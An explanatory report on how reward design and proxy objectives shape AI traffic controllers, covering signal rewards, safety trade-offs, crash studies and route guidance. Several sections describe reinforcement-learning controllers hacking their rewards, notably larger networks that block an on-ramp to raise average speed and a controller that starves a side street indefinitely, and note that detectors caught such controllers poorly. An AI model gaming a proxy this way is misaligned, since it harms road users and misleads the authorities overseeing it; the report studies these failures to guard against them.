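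Adding measures to a reward does not necessarily bring it closer to the real goal. In a simulation with steady traffic, Zheng and colleagues changed only the reward. Average travel time was 32 seconds when the reward used queue length, 106 when it used delay, and 40 when it used both. With traffic recorded at a junction in a Chinese city, average travel time was 74 seconds under their controller. It was 122 under an earlier learned controller with a more elaborate reward and more input data, about the same as under fixed-time lights.

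### The blocked ramp

The best-known traffic example of reward hacking comes from a simulated highway with an on-ramp. Pan and colleagues used a standard model of human driving for most of the cars, in which each car goes as fast as it can and slows down when it gets too close to the car ahead. Reinforcement learning controlled the acceleration of the few automated cars, based on the positions and speeds of those cars and the ones directly in front of and behind them. The real goal was to keep the average commute short without much acceleration. In one version, the reward used the average speed of all the cars instead of commute time.

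Small neural networks learned to merge the automated car onto the highway, which slowed traffic there slightly. Larger ones learned to keep the car stopped on the ramp, so the far more numerous human-driven cars on the highway did not have to brake for it.

A simple example shows why keeping cars on the ramp raised the controller's score. Suppose there are 15 cars, three of them on the ramp. If all of them merge and travel at 12 metres per second, the average speed is 12. If the three stay stopped on the ramp and the other 12 travel at 20, the average is 12 × 20 / 15 = 16. The score rises by a third, even though three drivers can't get onto the road.

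Average speed can stay the same while travel times grow, because a stopped car lowers the average by the same amount whether it has stood there for a minute or an hour. Over a 600-metre stretch, 15 merging cars take 50 seconds each, or 750 seconds in total. With the ramp closed, the 12 highway cars take 30 seconds each. If the other three waited for less than 100 seconds and then drove off at 20 metres per second, the total would still be below 750 seconds, and that saving is the reason for ramp metering. But if they wait ten minutes, the average journey for the 15 cars takes at least 150 seconds, three times as long as when everyone merged, even though the average speed during the wait is still 16 metres per second.

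More capable systems did worse at the real goal. Across their experiments, Pan and colleagues enlarged the networks by factors of 100 to 10,000, and in general the proxy score rose while the real score fell. When the system had finer control of the cars' acceleration, the proxy score stayed about the same and the real score fell. In the ramp experiment, the change came suddenly once the networks reached a certain size. Engineers who had tested only the smaller networks would have seen cars merging normally and had no sign that a larger network would stop them.

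The researchers tested four flawed rewards for traffic. Rewarding average speed instead of commute time, penalising lane changes too lightly, and measuring speed only near the merge each led to a sudden change in behaviour and worse real results. Penalising acceleration too lightly did no harm. Across traffic, a simulated pandemic, insulin dosing and the Atari game, five of nine flawed rewards made real results worse, four of them abruptly. The researchers built in the flaws deliberately, so these numbers don't show how often designers make such mistakes by accident.

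The researchers also tested whether software could spot the bad controllers by comparing their actions with those of a small, trusted one. A detector's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen bad controller as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. For the average-speed reward at the merge, the three detectors scored 53, 55 and 71 per cent. One of them reached 89 per cent on a different traffic problem, but a city could hardly rely on a detector that works on one road layout if it does little better than chance on another.

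### Staying close to human driving

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, returned to the blocked ramp with a possible remedy. They first asked why anyone would choose average speed as the objective. When they simulated cars that drove like people, higher speeds went with shorter commutes from one moment to the next. Drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so human traffic contains almost no examples of high average speed alongside long commutes. When Pan and colleagues compared whole runs of their trained controllers, they had found that higher speeds went with longer commutes. A city that checked average speed against its own traffic records would probably find that it went with shorter commutes, because those records come from human drivers.

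The remedy is to penalise the controller for bringing about situations that are rare in normal driving. In training it maximises

proxy reward − λ × √χ²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the controller's mix of situations and actions departs from the human one. To calculate χ², divide how often each situation occurs under the controller by how often it occurs under human driving, average these ratios over what the controller actually does, and subtract 1. Suppose human-driven cars spend 1 per cent of the time stopped on the ramp. A controller that doubles this to 2 per cent has a √χ² of about 0.1. One that keeps three cars in 15 there, or 20 per cent, has a √χ² of about 1.9. The small departure costs little and the blocked ramp costs 19 times as much.

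Laidlaw and colleagues scored each controller by commute time, expressed in negative thousands, so scores nearer zero are better. Imitating human drivers scored −2.28. Training on average speed alone scored −57.38, about 25 times worse. Training on average speed with the best penalty scored −1.15, about half the human figure, and training directly on the real goal scored −0.93. In this simulation, adding a suitable penalty to a flawed proxy gave most of the benefit of training on the real goal.

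The controller's performance depends heavily on the strength of the penalty. At a quarter of the best strength, it scored −54.35, hardly better than with no penalty. At half the best strength, the median of five training runs was good, at −1.35, but the runs varied so widely that at least one must have failed badly. The researchers found the best strength by trying several and comparing the real scores, but a designer who could measure the real score so easily might not need a proxy. Their theory gives an upper limit for the strength, at which the controller scored −1.85, still better than human driving. It would therefore be wise to start at that limit and accept a smaller gain.

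The method also relies on existing behaviour being acceptable. For traffic signals, the natural starting point would be the timing plan already in use. A penalty for departing from it would guard against bizarre new plans, but it would also preserve the old plan's faults, such as long pedestrian waits that the objective leaves out.

### One car on the side street

A similar problem can arise at an ordinary junction, even with the well-supported queue-length reward. Suppose half a car per second passes through the green light on a busy main road, and one car is waiting on the side street. To let it through, the controller must end the main road's green, allow five seconds for the yellow and all-red periods, give the side street three seconds of green, and take another five seconds to change back. The main road loses 13 seconds of green, enough time for 6.5 cars to pass.

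Serving the side street removes one car from the queues and leaves 6.5 more in them, so a controller that minimises queues will hold the side-street car for as long as the main road stays full. The length of the wait makes no difference, because a car counts as one whether it has waited ten seconds or ten minutes. Even a long line behind the car may not get it a green light. If the side street has a single lane that also empties at half a car per second, its green never moves more cars than the main road's would, and no cars move during the ten-second changeover.

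Holding the side-street car is the right choice by the controller's own measure. If the main road stays full for another ten minutes, 300 cars will pass in that time, and serving the side street would delay each of them by 13 seconds, or 3,900 seconds in all. Holding the side-street car delays it by 600 seconds. The proof by Zheng and colleagues applies, and the controller is keeping the average travel time down. But people expect more of a junction than a low average travel time. No council would knowingly choose a ten-minute red light, and a driver who meets one will probably conclude that the lights are broken and drive through.

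Traditional signal design largely avoids this by setting a maximum as well as a minimum length for every green. Some learned controllers have no maximum. In *Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control* (Cabrejas Egea, Howell and colleagues, 2020), the controller can extend a green by 0.6 seconds at a time for as long as it rates that as the best action.

The simplest fix is a maximum wait. If the controller must start changing the lights once a car has waited two minutes, and another car arrives as soon as the first has gone, the main road loses 13 seconds in every 133. That is about a tenth of its capacity, or 176 of 1,800 cars an hour. With a one-minute limit, it would lose about 320. Someone has to choose the limit, but at least the choice is visible and the lost capacity is easy to calculate.

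Designers can also give a car more weight in the objective the longer it waits. Suppose each car counts as one, plus one more for every 20 seconds it has waited. If the 6.5 main-road cars have waited 20 seconds each, they count as 13, and the car on the side street outweighs them after four minutes. If congestion worsens and the main-road cars have waited a minute each, they count as 26, and the side-street car must wait more than eight minutes. This method adapts to the traffic and interrupts the main road less when it is busiest, but it doesn't guarantee any driver a maximum wait. A steeper penalty shortens the side-street wait, but the lights change more often and more green time is lost.

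Researchers have also tried squaring the queue in the reward, but this does not help, because they add up all the queues before squaring the total. With ten cars on the main road and one on the side street, holding the single car gives 11² = 121 and serving it gives 16.5², about 272, so squaring makes the penalty for letting the car go even larger.

### Which reward works best

Cabrejas Egea and colleagues compared a dozen rewards in a simulation of a real four-way junction in Greater Manchester. They calibrated the simulation with three and a half months of camera data. The controller received only what those cameras could measure, and it chose between green for the main road and green for the side roads. The researchers trained it ten times with each reward and tested the best of the ten in 100 simulated runs at each of three traffic levels. The table shows the average number of seconds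 a vehicle spent stopped, for some of the rewards and for two controllers that do not learn.

| Reward or controller | 1,714 vehicles an hour | 2,117 | 2,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed, scaled by demand | 6.1 | 8.2 | 14.3 |
| Average speed | 6.2 | 8.6 | 15.0 |
| Queue length | 6.6 | 9.0 | 16.2 |
| Stopped time | 6.6 | 11.9 | 26.3 |
| Change in delay | 8.3 | 13.5 | 22.5 |
| Throughput | 28.0 | 51.2 | 55.7 |
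| Longest queue first (no learning) | 6.3 | 9.5 | 21.3 |
| Vehicle-actuated lights (no learning) | 8.7 | 14.8 | 27.9 |

Average speed, the reward that led the controller to block the ramp, did best in Manchester. The ramp example suggests why. Stopping three of the 15 cars raised the average speed from 12 to 16, but stopping six would have left it at 9 × 20 / 15 = 12, the same as letting everyone merge. Average speed rewards a controller for stopping a few cars so that many others can go faster. The side roads in Manchester carry a lot of traffic, so holding all of it back would probably have lowered the average. At a junction where a car arrives on the side street only every few minutes, the same reward could do much worse.

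The researchers judged the controllers by stopped time, but rewarding it directly did not give the best result. At the highest level of traffic, it led to 26 seconds of stopped time, compared with 14 for the best speed reward. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues suggest that speed suits the learning method better because it describes the present moment, whereas stopped time carries over from earlier decisions. Speed also captures crawling cars, which stopped time misses. A goal that is hard to learn from may produce a worse controller than a good proxy, so designers cannot assume that rewarding the real goal will work best.

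Throughput was the worst reward by a wide margin. Wei and colleagues say it helps reduce travel time, especially on congested networks, but at this junction, in light traffic, it left vehicles stopped for three times as long as ordinary actuated lights did. This is probably because every car gets through eventually, so over a long period the count is much the same under a good plan and a bad one. The change in delay, which seven earlier studies had favoured, was also among the weaker rewards.

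The ranking should be treated with some caution. The published figures for queue length are identical to those for a reward based on lost time, in all three columns and to the last decimal, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error. Zheng and colleagues found queue length the best of the rewards they tried, but they did not try speed. The Manchester results are averages over all vehicles, so they don't show the longest wait on the side roads. The simulation also left out the junction's pedestrian stage.

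### From the simulator to the street

A system trained in a simulator may control real traffic poorly even if its reward was well chosen. *Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) divides the possible differences between the simulator and the street into four kinds. The controller may receive different observations, for instance because a detector has failed. Its actions may take effect late, or the signal cabinet may reject them. Traffic may move differently, as it does in rain or snow. Finally, the authority may judge the result by a different objective from the one used in training.

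The study tested each difference separately on ten simulated road networks, based on places in the United States, Germany and China, using two learned controllers and 18 methods of reducing the damage. All four kinds of difference made the controllers perform worse. Delayed action did the most harm. The controllers chose a phase every ten seconds, but each choice took effect only after 20 to 60 seconds. Limits on which phase could follow which did relatively little harm. Among the sensor problems, failed detectors had the smallest typical effect, and a shortened detection zone, such as a camera that covers only eight cars, had the largest.

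The size of the damage did not predict how easy it was to repair. The delay before a command took effect did the most damage, but existing methods corrected it best, mainly by predicting the traffic at the time the command would take effect. Methods that corrected for differences in sensing, traffic and objectives could help on one network and do harm on another.

Al Rafi and colleagues tested the effect of proxies by training controllers on their usual rewards and then scoring them on hidden objectives, which were weighted towards efficiency, emissions, safety or fairness. The training simulator did not include some parts of these objectives, such as carbon dioxide and near-collisions. The controllers performed worse than one trained directly on the hidden objective. The researchers found no existing method designed for this problem, so they built three. One estimates the hidden weights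 from a series of test runs, retrains the controller, and goes back to the original if that scores better. It can therefore never do worse than no repair, unlike the other two. All three need a real score after each test run, and a city would struggle to supply one for safety because crashes at any one junction are rare.

A controller can also fail after training because traffic changes, even if its objective is sound. Zheng and colleagues trained one on a day of recorded traffic and tested it on the next. It performed well until about seven in the evening, when traffic rose abruptly in a way it had not on the first day, and a jam formed. A version that continued learning during the second day kept travel times low. On a real street, however, continued learning would mean more trial and error with actual drivers, and it would give a system with a bad proxy more time to learn to exploit it.

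### Whether it has happened on real roads

The evidence for reward hacking in traffic comes from simulation. Both research teams that studied the blocked ramp produced it in the same family of simulators, and neither reports a case from a public road. In September 2026, Al Rafi and colleagues were still using a second simulator in place of real roads, and it simulated only vehicles. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues write that their work has since been used to manage real traffic, with help from Transport for Greater Manchester, but their paper gives no results from that use. Outside traffic, reward hacking has occurred in systems in public use. Pan and colleagues cite YouTube, where optimising for watch time harmed users' satisfaction.

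The lack of reported cases on the road is only mildly reassuring. Few cities have let a learned controller set signal timings, and the maximum green times set in roadside cabinets would prevent the most extreme behaviour in many places. A trial could also miss the problem, because public results usually give average journey times. At the junction with one car on the side street, holding that car for ten minutes improves the average by about 11 seconds, which would be reported as a success. The longest wait on each approach would reveal the problem, and Moreton Bay's pilot could publish it alongside the average.

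## How traffic optimisation can make roads less safe

Road deaths and injuries are too rare for a short trial of new traffic signals to show whether safety has changed, so engineers instead measure how smoothly traffic flows or how often road users nearly collide. Both are proxy objectives, and each can improve while injuries increase.

*Developing Crash Modification Factors for Adaptive Signal Control Technologies* (2021), a study for the US Federal Highway Administration, reviews earlier work on both proxies. According to one survey in the review, adaptive signals improve safety indirectly by reducing stops, delays and queues. The survey also found that they raised average speeds in 35 per cent of cases, which could work against safety.

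Researchers call a near-miss a conflict and grade it by the time to collision, the number of seconds until two road users would hit each other if neither braked or swerved. One severity index in the review is

severity = exp(−½ × (time to collision / reaction time)²)

For a reaction time of two seconds, a conflict one second from collision scores 0.88, and a conflict four seconds away scores 0.14. The index leaves out speed, so two cars about to collide at 10 km/h score the same as two about to collide at 70 km/h.

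Adaptive signals can also change the types of near-miss that occur. In a simulation of two Utah roads, the adaptive system SCATS reduced total conflicts and those between cars following each other, but increased conflicts between cars crossing paths or changing lanes. Cars protect people less well from the side than from behind, so injuries could rise even if total conflicts fall. At two junctions in Surrey, British Columbia, researchers who analysed video found that conflicts rose by 16 to 69 per cent, depending on the road, after adaptive control was introduced. Travel times rose there too, so the system may simply have been badly set up.

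### Faster traffic

Clearing a queue reduces rear-end crashes because fewer drivers come up behind stationary traffic, but it also lets traffic move faster, which tends to make the remaining crashes worse. *Risk Aware Reservoir Control for Safer Urban Traffic Networks* (Hammerl, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that crash risk tends to peak in congestion, and describes findings on the link between average speed and the number of crashes as mixed. The effect of speed on severity is much better established.

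A common way to estimate it is the power model, which the Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson set out in 2004:

crashes after = crashes before × (new speed / old speed)ⁿ

The exponent n is 2 for all crashes that injure someone, 3 for those that kill or seriously injure, and 4 for fatal ones. Suppose a district has 100 injury crashes a year, of which 20 are serious or fatal and two are fatal. If better signals raise driving speeds by 10 per cent, from 40 to 44 km/h, the model predicts 121 injury crashes, of which about 27 are serious or fatal and about three are fatal. Fatal crashes rise by 46 per cent. Nilsson worked mainly from changes to speed limits on Swedish rural roads, and crashes probably increase less steeply with speed in towns.

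Braking distances help explain why a few kilometres an hour matter. If a child steps out 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 40 km/h, a driver who takes a second to react and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, will stop just short of the child. If the car had been travelling at 44 km/h, it would still be doing 23 km/h when it reached the child.

The model uses the speed of cars while they are moving, whereas most signal trials report an average that includes time spent waiting at lights. A kilometre driven at 50 km/h with 48 seconds at a red light takes two minutes, an average of 30 km/h. Cutting the wait to 28 seconds raises the average to 36 km/h, even though the car is driven no faster. The survey's finding that average speeds often rose could therefore mean that cars were driven faster or that they waited less. To find out whether new signals have led people to drive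 faster, a city has to measure speeds between junctions.

Signal timing can also slow drivers down. With junctions 250 metres apart, an offset of 18 seconds between their green lights suits someone driving at 50 km/h. An offset of 22.5 seconds suits 40 km/h, and a driver who does 50 arrives 4.5 seconds before the light turns green. Regular drivers will learn that speeding gains them nothing. A controller rewarded for average speed, the best reward in the Manchester simulation, has no incentive to choose the longer offset.

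### People the system does not count

Fast cars harm pedestrians and cyclists most, yet the objectives of learned controllers rarely include these road users. In *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity*, Zhang, Nassir and colleagues (2026) reviewed 44 recent papers on learned control of several junctions at once. Two included pedestrians in the reward, and a third included a measure of vehicle collision risk. The rest used rewards for things like shorter queues and higher vehicle throughput.

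Leaving pedestrians out of the reward makes their waits longer, and long waits lead some of them to cross on red. *Reducing pedestrian delay at traffic signals* (Vallyon and Turner, 2011) measured pedestrian delays well above 30 seconds in Auckland and Wellington, two cities that use SCATS. Its surveys suggested that frustration starts to grow out of proportion to the delay after about 20 to 30 seconds. Two out of three pedestrians said they were willing to walk on a steady red signal. Not all of them would necessarily do it, but their answers suggest that some pedestrians may not stay on the kerb if a controller adds 20 seconds to their wait.

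A fixed plan with an equally long cycle would also produce these delays, so adaptive control is not necessarily to blame. Vallyon and Turner trace much of the problem to engineers setting up junctions for the morning and evening rush. At lunchtime there are fewer cars and far more people on foot, but the timings still favour cars.

They also simulated signals timed to reduce the average delay per person, assuming 1.3 people in each vehicle. If ten cars and 20 pedestrians are waiting, a controller that counts only vehicles gives the cars a weight of ten and the pedestrians none, while one that counts people gives the cars 13 and the pedestrians 20. Retiming three junctions this way at lunchtime, along with some other changes, cut the average delay from 52 seconds to 31 at one, from 39 to 24 at another and from 36 to 22 at the third. Drivers lost little time, but the junctions had to run independently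 outside the rush hours, without coordinated green lights along the road.

Zhang and colleagues apply the idea to reinforcement learning. Their controller's reward falls as more people are delayed, whether on foot, in cars or on public transport. In simulations of a Melbourne corridor, it delayed fewer people than other learned controllers did. The reward still does not include injuries, so any safety benefit would come from people having less reason to take risks.

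Including pedestrians in a traffic system's objective is of little use if the system can't count them. *Max pressure* control gives green to the traffic streams whose queues most exceed the queues ahead of them. *A Max Pressure Algorithm for Traffic Signals Considering Pedestrian Queues* (2024) extends this to people waiting at the kerb, but acknowledges that they are difficult or impossible to count accurately with the equipment at most junctions. When the researchers added errors to the counts, the controller picked the longest pedestrian queue less often and reduced pedestrian delay by less.

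Someone already on the crossing is easier to detect. *No Pedestrian Left Behind* (2026) describes a system that extends the pedestrian signal if it detects people still in the road as the time runs out. The share of crossings in which someone was stranded fell from 9.1 per cent with fixed timing to 2.6 per cent. The system left the timing of about 88 per cent of cycles unchanged, and the longest pedestrian signal grew from 22 seconds to 28, so drivers were delayed only slightly. Stranding is itself a proxy for safety, though a good one, because a person in the road when the cars get a green light is in obvious danger.

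An inductive loop adjusted for cars may not detect a bicycle, which contains little metal, particularly if the rider stops away from the wire. On a side street where the light changes only when the loop detects a vehicle, an undetected cyclist has to wait until a car arrives, and many will eventually ride through the red light.

A green light may be too short for a cyclist to cross safely. Suppose a side street gets three seconds of green, then five seconds of yellow and all-red. A cyclist who sets off one second into the green, accelerates gently to 18 km/h and has 30 metres to cross needs until 9.5 seconds after the green began. The main road gets its green at eight seconds. A car accelerating normally would have cleared the junction two seconds earlier. The safety interlock prevented conflicting greens, but somebody chose its minimum times with cars in mind.

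### Outages on England's smart motorways

An AI traffic manager also depends on information that may stop arriving. This has happened on England's motorways, although no AI was involved. According to LBC's *Smart motorway safety systems frequently fail, investigation finds*, England built 193 miles of motorway on which the hard shoulder is a permanent traffic lane, because this added capacity more cheaply than widening the road. A driver whose car breaks down there may have to stop in a lane of moving traffic.

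Technology was meant to make up for the missing hard shoulder. In *Stopped vehicle detection upgrades*, National Highways, the government-owned company that runs the motorways, promised radar to detect stopped vehicles on every stretch without a hard shoulder by the end of September 2022. Once operators know about a stopped car, they can close the lane and lower the speed limit on overhead signs. An older system, MIDAS, measures traffic and sets signs automatically as congestion builds up, but it is less suited to spotting one stationary car on a quiet road at night.

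Records that the BBC's *Panorama* obtained through freedom of information requests show that smart motorway technology lost power 392 times between June 2022 and February 2024 (*Claims that smart motorways tech leaves drivers at risk*); LBC gives 397. Junction 18 of the M6 had no signs, signals, cameras or radar for five days in July 2023. Highways Magazine reports that 174 of the outages happened in the last six months of that period, about 29 a month, compared with roughly 15 a month before that.

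During an outage like the one on the M6, operators get no automatic alert when a car stops in a lane. If the driver phones for help, the operators still can't use the signs there to close the lane, because the signs aren't working. If the lane carries 1,500 vehicles an hour, 250 drivers will come up behind the stationary car in ten minutes, and each will have to notice it without warning.

Highways Magazine also reports 2,331 faults in the stopped-vehicle radar in 2022, lasting more than five days on average. National Highways replies in *BBC Panorama on smart motorway technology* that it fixed most of them within 48 hours. Both can be true, because if 80 faults last a day each and 20 last 22 days, most are fixed within 48 hours and the average is still over five days. The average is the better guide to how long the road goes without radar cover. National Highways adds that it warns drivers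 of planned outages and aims to warn them of unplanned ones on signs ahead of the affected stretch.

The two sides also quote different risks. Auto Express' *Faulty smart motorway tech putting drivers in danger* reports that a breakdown is three times as likely to end in death or serious injury on a smart motorway as on one with a hard shoulder. Newswav's *Smart motorway safety systems frequently fail, investigation finds* reports that National Highways maintains smart motorways are safer overall. Again, both claims can be true. If breakdowns account for 5 per cent of serious harm, tripling that harm adds 10 per cent to the total, and a 15 per cent fall in all other serious harm would more than offset it. Drivers who break down would still face the higher risk, however. The government stopped building new smart motorways in 2023 because of cost and safety concerns.

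A motorway without a hard shoulder has no simpler way of working to fall back on when its technology fails, unlike traffic lights that lose their central computer. Edmund King, president of the AA, a motoring organisation, told *Panorama* that without its technology such a road was "not even a basic motorway". An optimiser creates the same dependence on technology when it reclaims spare road space, shortens safety margins or runs vehicles closer together, and the road gains capacity long before the first outage.

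### Crash studies of adaptive signals

There is also evidence that adaptive signals prevent crashes. Researchers express the effect as a crash modification factor, which is the number of crashes with the treatment divided by the number expected without it. A factor of 0.87 means 13 per cent fewer crashes. The FHWA study estimated these factors in three American states. The table gives its main results, and an asterisk marks changes that were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

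| State | Junctions and design | All crashes | Fatal and injury | Side-on | Rear-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 45 treated, 42 for comparison | 1.04 | 1.03 | 1.24 | 0.94 |
| Texas | 25 treated, no comparison group | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.03 | 0.56* |
| Virginia | 68 treated, no comparison group | 0.87 | 0.64* | 0.60* | 1.02 |

The Florida evaluation had the best design. Its comparison junctions got the same kind of system in 2017, just after the study period, so the authorities had considered them suitable too. The researchers found no clear change in total crashes or injuries. Side-on crashes rose by about a fifth, which was statistically significant under one method. A second method, which allows for more sources of uncertainty, gave a similar estimate, but its 95 per cent range ran from a 5 per cent fall to a 61 per cent rise. FHWA concluded that there was no evidence of a change,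 which is a little too reassuring given that most of that range is an increase.

The FHWA analysis found 36 per cent fewer fatal and injury crashes in Virginia, but 50 of the 68 junctions had only one year of data after installation, and the others had two. (The summary at the end of the crash analysis gives the number of junctions as 50.) An earlier study of 47 Virginia junctions, which FHWA reviews, found 17 per cent fewer crashes in total, mostly because there were fewer collisions that damaged only vehicles. The FHWA analysis found no fall in those collisions. Because the two studies find the benefit at opposite ends of the severity scale, it is hard to rely on either for an estimate of lives saved.

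The 44 per cent fall in rear-end crashes in Texas is relative to a trend that was rising by about 16 per cent a year, so the number of crashes fell by less than that. The study also had only two years of data from before the signals were installed. In the fitted model, rear-end crashes are back at their level in the year before installation by the third year after it, if traffic and road layout stay the same.

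*Estimating safety effects of adaptive signal control technology* (Khattak and colleagues, 2018) examined Surtrac and another system, InSync. It estimated that they reduced all crashes by 13 per cent (a factor of 0.87) and fatal and injury crashes by 36 per cent (a factor of 0.64). The CMF Clearinghouse, the official American register of such results, gives the study three stars in its entry *Install adaptive traffic signal control* and lists a standard error of 0.058 for the 0.87 factor. The true reduction in all crashes could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 24 per cent.

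In before-and-after studies, a fall in crashes can also be due to chance. Suppose 100 junctions each average ten crashes a year, with random variation from one year to the next. The worst ten in any year will have about 16 each. If a city installs new signals at those ten and the signals do nothing, the junctions will still average about ten crashes the next year, a fall of more than a third. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The FHWA review mentions a study of one junction in Zagreb, with a single year of data, that reported a 35 per cent fall.

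The usual correction, the empirical Bayes method, estimates how many crashes a junction should expect by mixing its own record with the record of similar junctions:

expected crashes = w × prediction from similar junctions + (1 − w) × observed crashes

The weight w given to the prediction is larger when similar junctions differ little from one another. With one year of Florida's data, a junction predicted to have 10 crashes would get a w of about 0.43. If it had 16 crashes, the expected number would be 13.4. If it then had 12 the next year, a simple comparison would show a fall of 25 per cent, while the corrected comparison would show a fall of about 10 per cent. Khattak and colleagues used this method, as did one of the two Florida analyses. The Texas and Virginia analyses used several years of records and a fitted trend, which gives less protection when the series is short.

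Cities usually choose adaptive signals to relieve congestion rather than because of a bad year for crashes, so regression to the mean probably inflates these results less than it would for speed cameras. But Tang (2020), in *Crash Modification Factors for Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, found that earlier studies tended to have small samples or weak designs, and mixed results. The Florida, Texas and Virginia data also have no separate count of crashes involving pedestrians or cyclists. A system could therefore improve every figure in the table while making crossing the road more dangerous, and since the roads studied were wide urban arteries, there may have been too few pedestrians for anyone to notice. None of these studies covers a controller that learned its own timing rules.

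### A controller that weighs accidents against delay

Designers can put safety into the objective instead of hoping that it follows from better flow. Hammerl and colleagues built a controller for a simplified Copenhagen with two areas, the city core and the motorways around it. The controller decides how many cars may pass from the motorways into the core. It expects accidents in each area at an hourly rate of

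rate = α × vehicles present + after-effects of recent accidents + η × speed difference between the areas

With the study's lower settings for the core, 5,000 vehicles produce 0.75 accidents an hour. Each accident adds 0.4 to the hourly rate, because crashes tend to come in clusters. Half of that increase is gone after 35 minutes. A speed difference of 50 km/h adds only 0.025 to the rate.

The controller then minimises total delay plus a weight times the expected number of accidents. The weight is the extra travel time per vehicle that the operator would accept to prevent one accident. For each weight, Hammerl and colleagues ran 300 simulations of an hour in which 12,000 vehicles set off.

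| Delay accepted per vehicle to prevent one accident | Average travel time | Accidents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 7.9 minutes | 4.00 |
| 20 seconds | 8.1 minutes | 3.06 |
| 40 seconds | 8.2 minutes | 2.92 |

Without control, journeys took 10 to 11 minutes and there were about 4.5 accidents. Even with a weight of zero, the controller prevented some accidents, because accidents block roads and cause delay. Preventing more of them made journeys longer. Raising the weight from zero to 20 seconds added about 12 seconds per vehicle, or 40 hours of driving time in total, and prevented nearly one more accident. The next increase added another 20 hours and prevented only about a seventh of an accident. The travel times are rounded, so the added hours are approximate, but the second increase clearly prevented far fewer accidents per extra hour of driving.

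Because the weight on accidents is set as a delay per vehicle, its total value depends on the traffic. Twenty seconds for each of 12,000 vehicles makes an accident worth 67 hours of delay. In a quiet hour with 1,200 vehicles, the same setting makes it worth less than seven. If the operator left the setting alone, the controller would allow ten times as much total delay to prevent an accident at eight in the morning as at midnight.

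The controller also counts all accidents equally, whether they scrape a bumper or kill someone. In the lower settings, a vehicle in the core adds three times as much to the accident rate as one on the motorway, so the controller can lower the rate by holding traffic outside the city, as it did for about the first 15 minutes of the simulation. If the average motorway accident does more than three times as much harm as one on a city street, which is quite possible given the speeds, holding cars there could reduce accidents but increase injuries.

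A further setting, which the researchers call risk aversion, penalises variation in the number of accidents. They left it at zero in these simulations. Raising it makes the number of accidents more predictable but increases the average, and few people would consider that safer.

The model uses a map of Copenhagen's roads, but its accident rates are assumptions meant to reflect general differences between city streets and motorways. The reductions of up to 35 per cent therefore apply to the model, and might be quite different in the real city.

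### Stopping all traffic

If the designers removed delay from the objective and minimised only accidents, the controller would close every entrance permanently, because the predicted accident rate rises with the number of vehicles. The formula would still predict an accident about every 25 hours on the empty network, because its speed-difference term applies even when nobody is driving. The study's actual objective rules out permanent closure by including delay, since cars kept out would wait forever and the total delay would grow without limit.

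Although a city would quickly switch off such a system, the example shows that "as safe as possible" is an incomplete instruction. Stopping traffic prevents road deaths but causes other deaths that the system does not count, such as those of patients whose ambulances cannot move. A system that slows traffic too much is more plausible. By the power model, halving speeds from 40 to 20 km/h would cut fatal crashes by about 94 per cent, and a controller designed only to minimise road deaths would then reduce speeds further, to 10 km/h.

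Adding a weight for delay solves this, but the weight also sets how much saved time justifies an injury. If one accident counts the same as 67 hours of delay, saving 12,000 drivers 21 seconds each, or 70 hours in total, justifies one more accident. Authorities make comparable trade-offs whenever they set a speed limit or decide against building a footbridge. A learning system makes them continually, at whatever rate the weight implies, and can find thousands of small trade-offs that no official would have approved individually.

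A limit works differently, because the system cannot exceed it however much time that would save. The designers might require that no pedestrian waits more than 60 seconds and let the system minimise delay within that rule. With one five-second walk signal per cycle, the junction with the 144-second cycle would then need a cycle of at most 65 seconds. By Webster's formula, a 65-second cycle can serve about 1,580 vehicles an hour in the busiest lanes, but demand is 1,700. The council would have to send some 120 vehicles an hour elsewhere, rebuild the junction or let pedestrians wait longer, and the software cannot determine which of these is right.

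## How route guidance and signal timing can slow the whole network

Diverting 120 vehicles an hour from an overloaded junction shortens its queues but adds traffic to other roads. Whether this makes traffic more efficient depends on whose time the system counts. For one driver, the most efficient route is the fastest. An efficient junction keeps down delays for the traffic passing through it. An efficient network keeps down the total time of all journeys, including time spent waiting to enter it.

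The fastest route for one driver can slow the network as a whole. Suppose a driver saves two minutes by turning into a busy street and slows each of the next 300 cars by one second. Together those cars lose five minutes, so total travel time across the network rises by three minutes. An app that looks for the fastest route for that driver does not count the delay to the other drivers.

### Braess's example

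The German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed in 1968 that a new road can slow everyone down when drivers each choose their own route. In a common example, 4,000 cars cross a town by two routes. The northern route starts with a narrow road, which takes one minute for every 100 cars using it, and ends with a wide road, which always takes 45 minutes. The southern route has the wide road first and the narrow road last. With 2,000 cars on each route, everyone takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

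The town then opens a link between the midpoints of the two routes, and the link takes almost no time to drive. Drivers can now take one narrow road, cross the link and finish on the other narrow road. The first driver to try this needs only 20 + 20 = 40 minutes. Others follow until all 4,000 cars use both narrow roads, and the journey takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. Nobody gains by going back, because a driver who returned to either wide road would need 40 + 45 = 85 minutes.

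The 80-minute pattern is a user equilibrium, in which no driver can save time by being the only one to change route. The system optimum is the pattern with the lowest total travel time. Closing the link brings the journey back to 65 minutes and saves the 4,000 drivers a total of 1,000 hours, but the resulting pattern is not quite the optimum. The table shows what happens if some cars use the link and the rest divide evenly between the old routes.

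| Cars using the link | Minutes via the link | Minutes by the old routes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 for the first to try it | 65 | 65 |
| 500 | 45 | 67.5 | 64.7 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 70 | 65 |
| 2,000 | 60 | 75 | 67.5 |
| 4,000 | 80 | 85 for anyone who goes back | 80 |

The best number of cars on the link is 500. An AI traffic manager could share the benefit fairly by giving each driver the quick route one day in eight. Each driver would then save two and a half minutes over eight days compared with closing the link. That is hardly worth the trouble, and a barrier is much easier to enforce.

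A manager that leaves the link open but doesn't recommend it relies on drivers to follow its advice, even though the link is the faster choice in every row of the table. Up to a quarter of drivers can ignore the advice without raising the average above 65 minutes. But when a quarter ignore it, they take 50 minutes while those who follow it take 70, so drivers probably won't keep following it for long.

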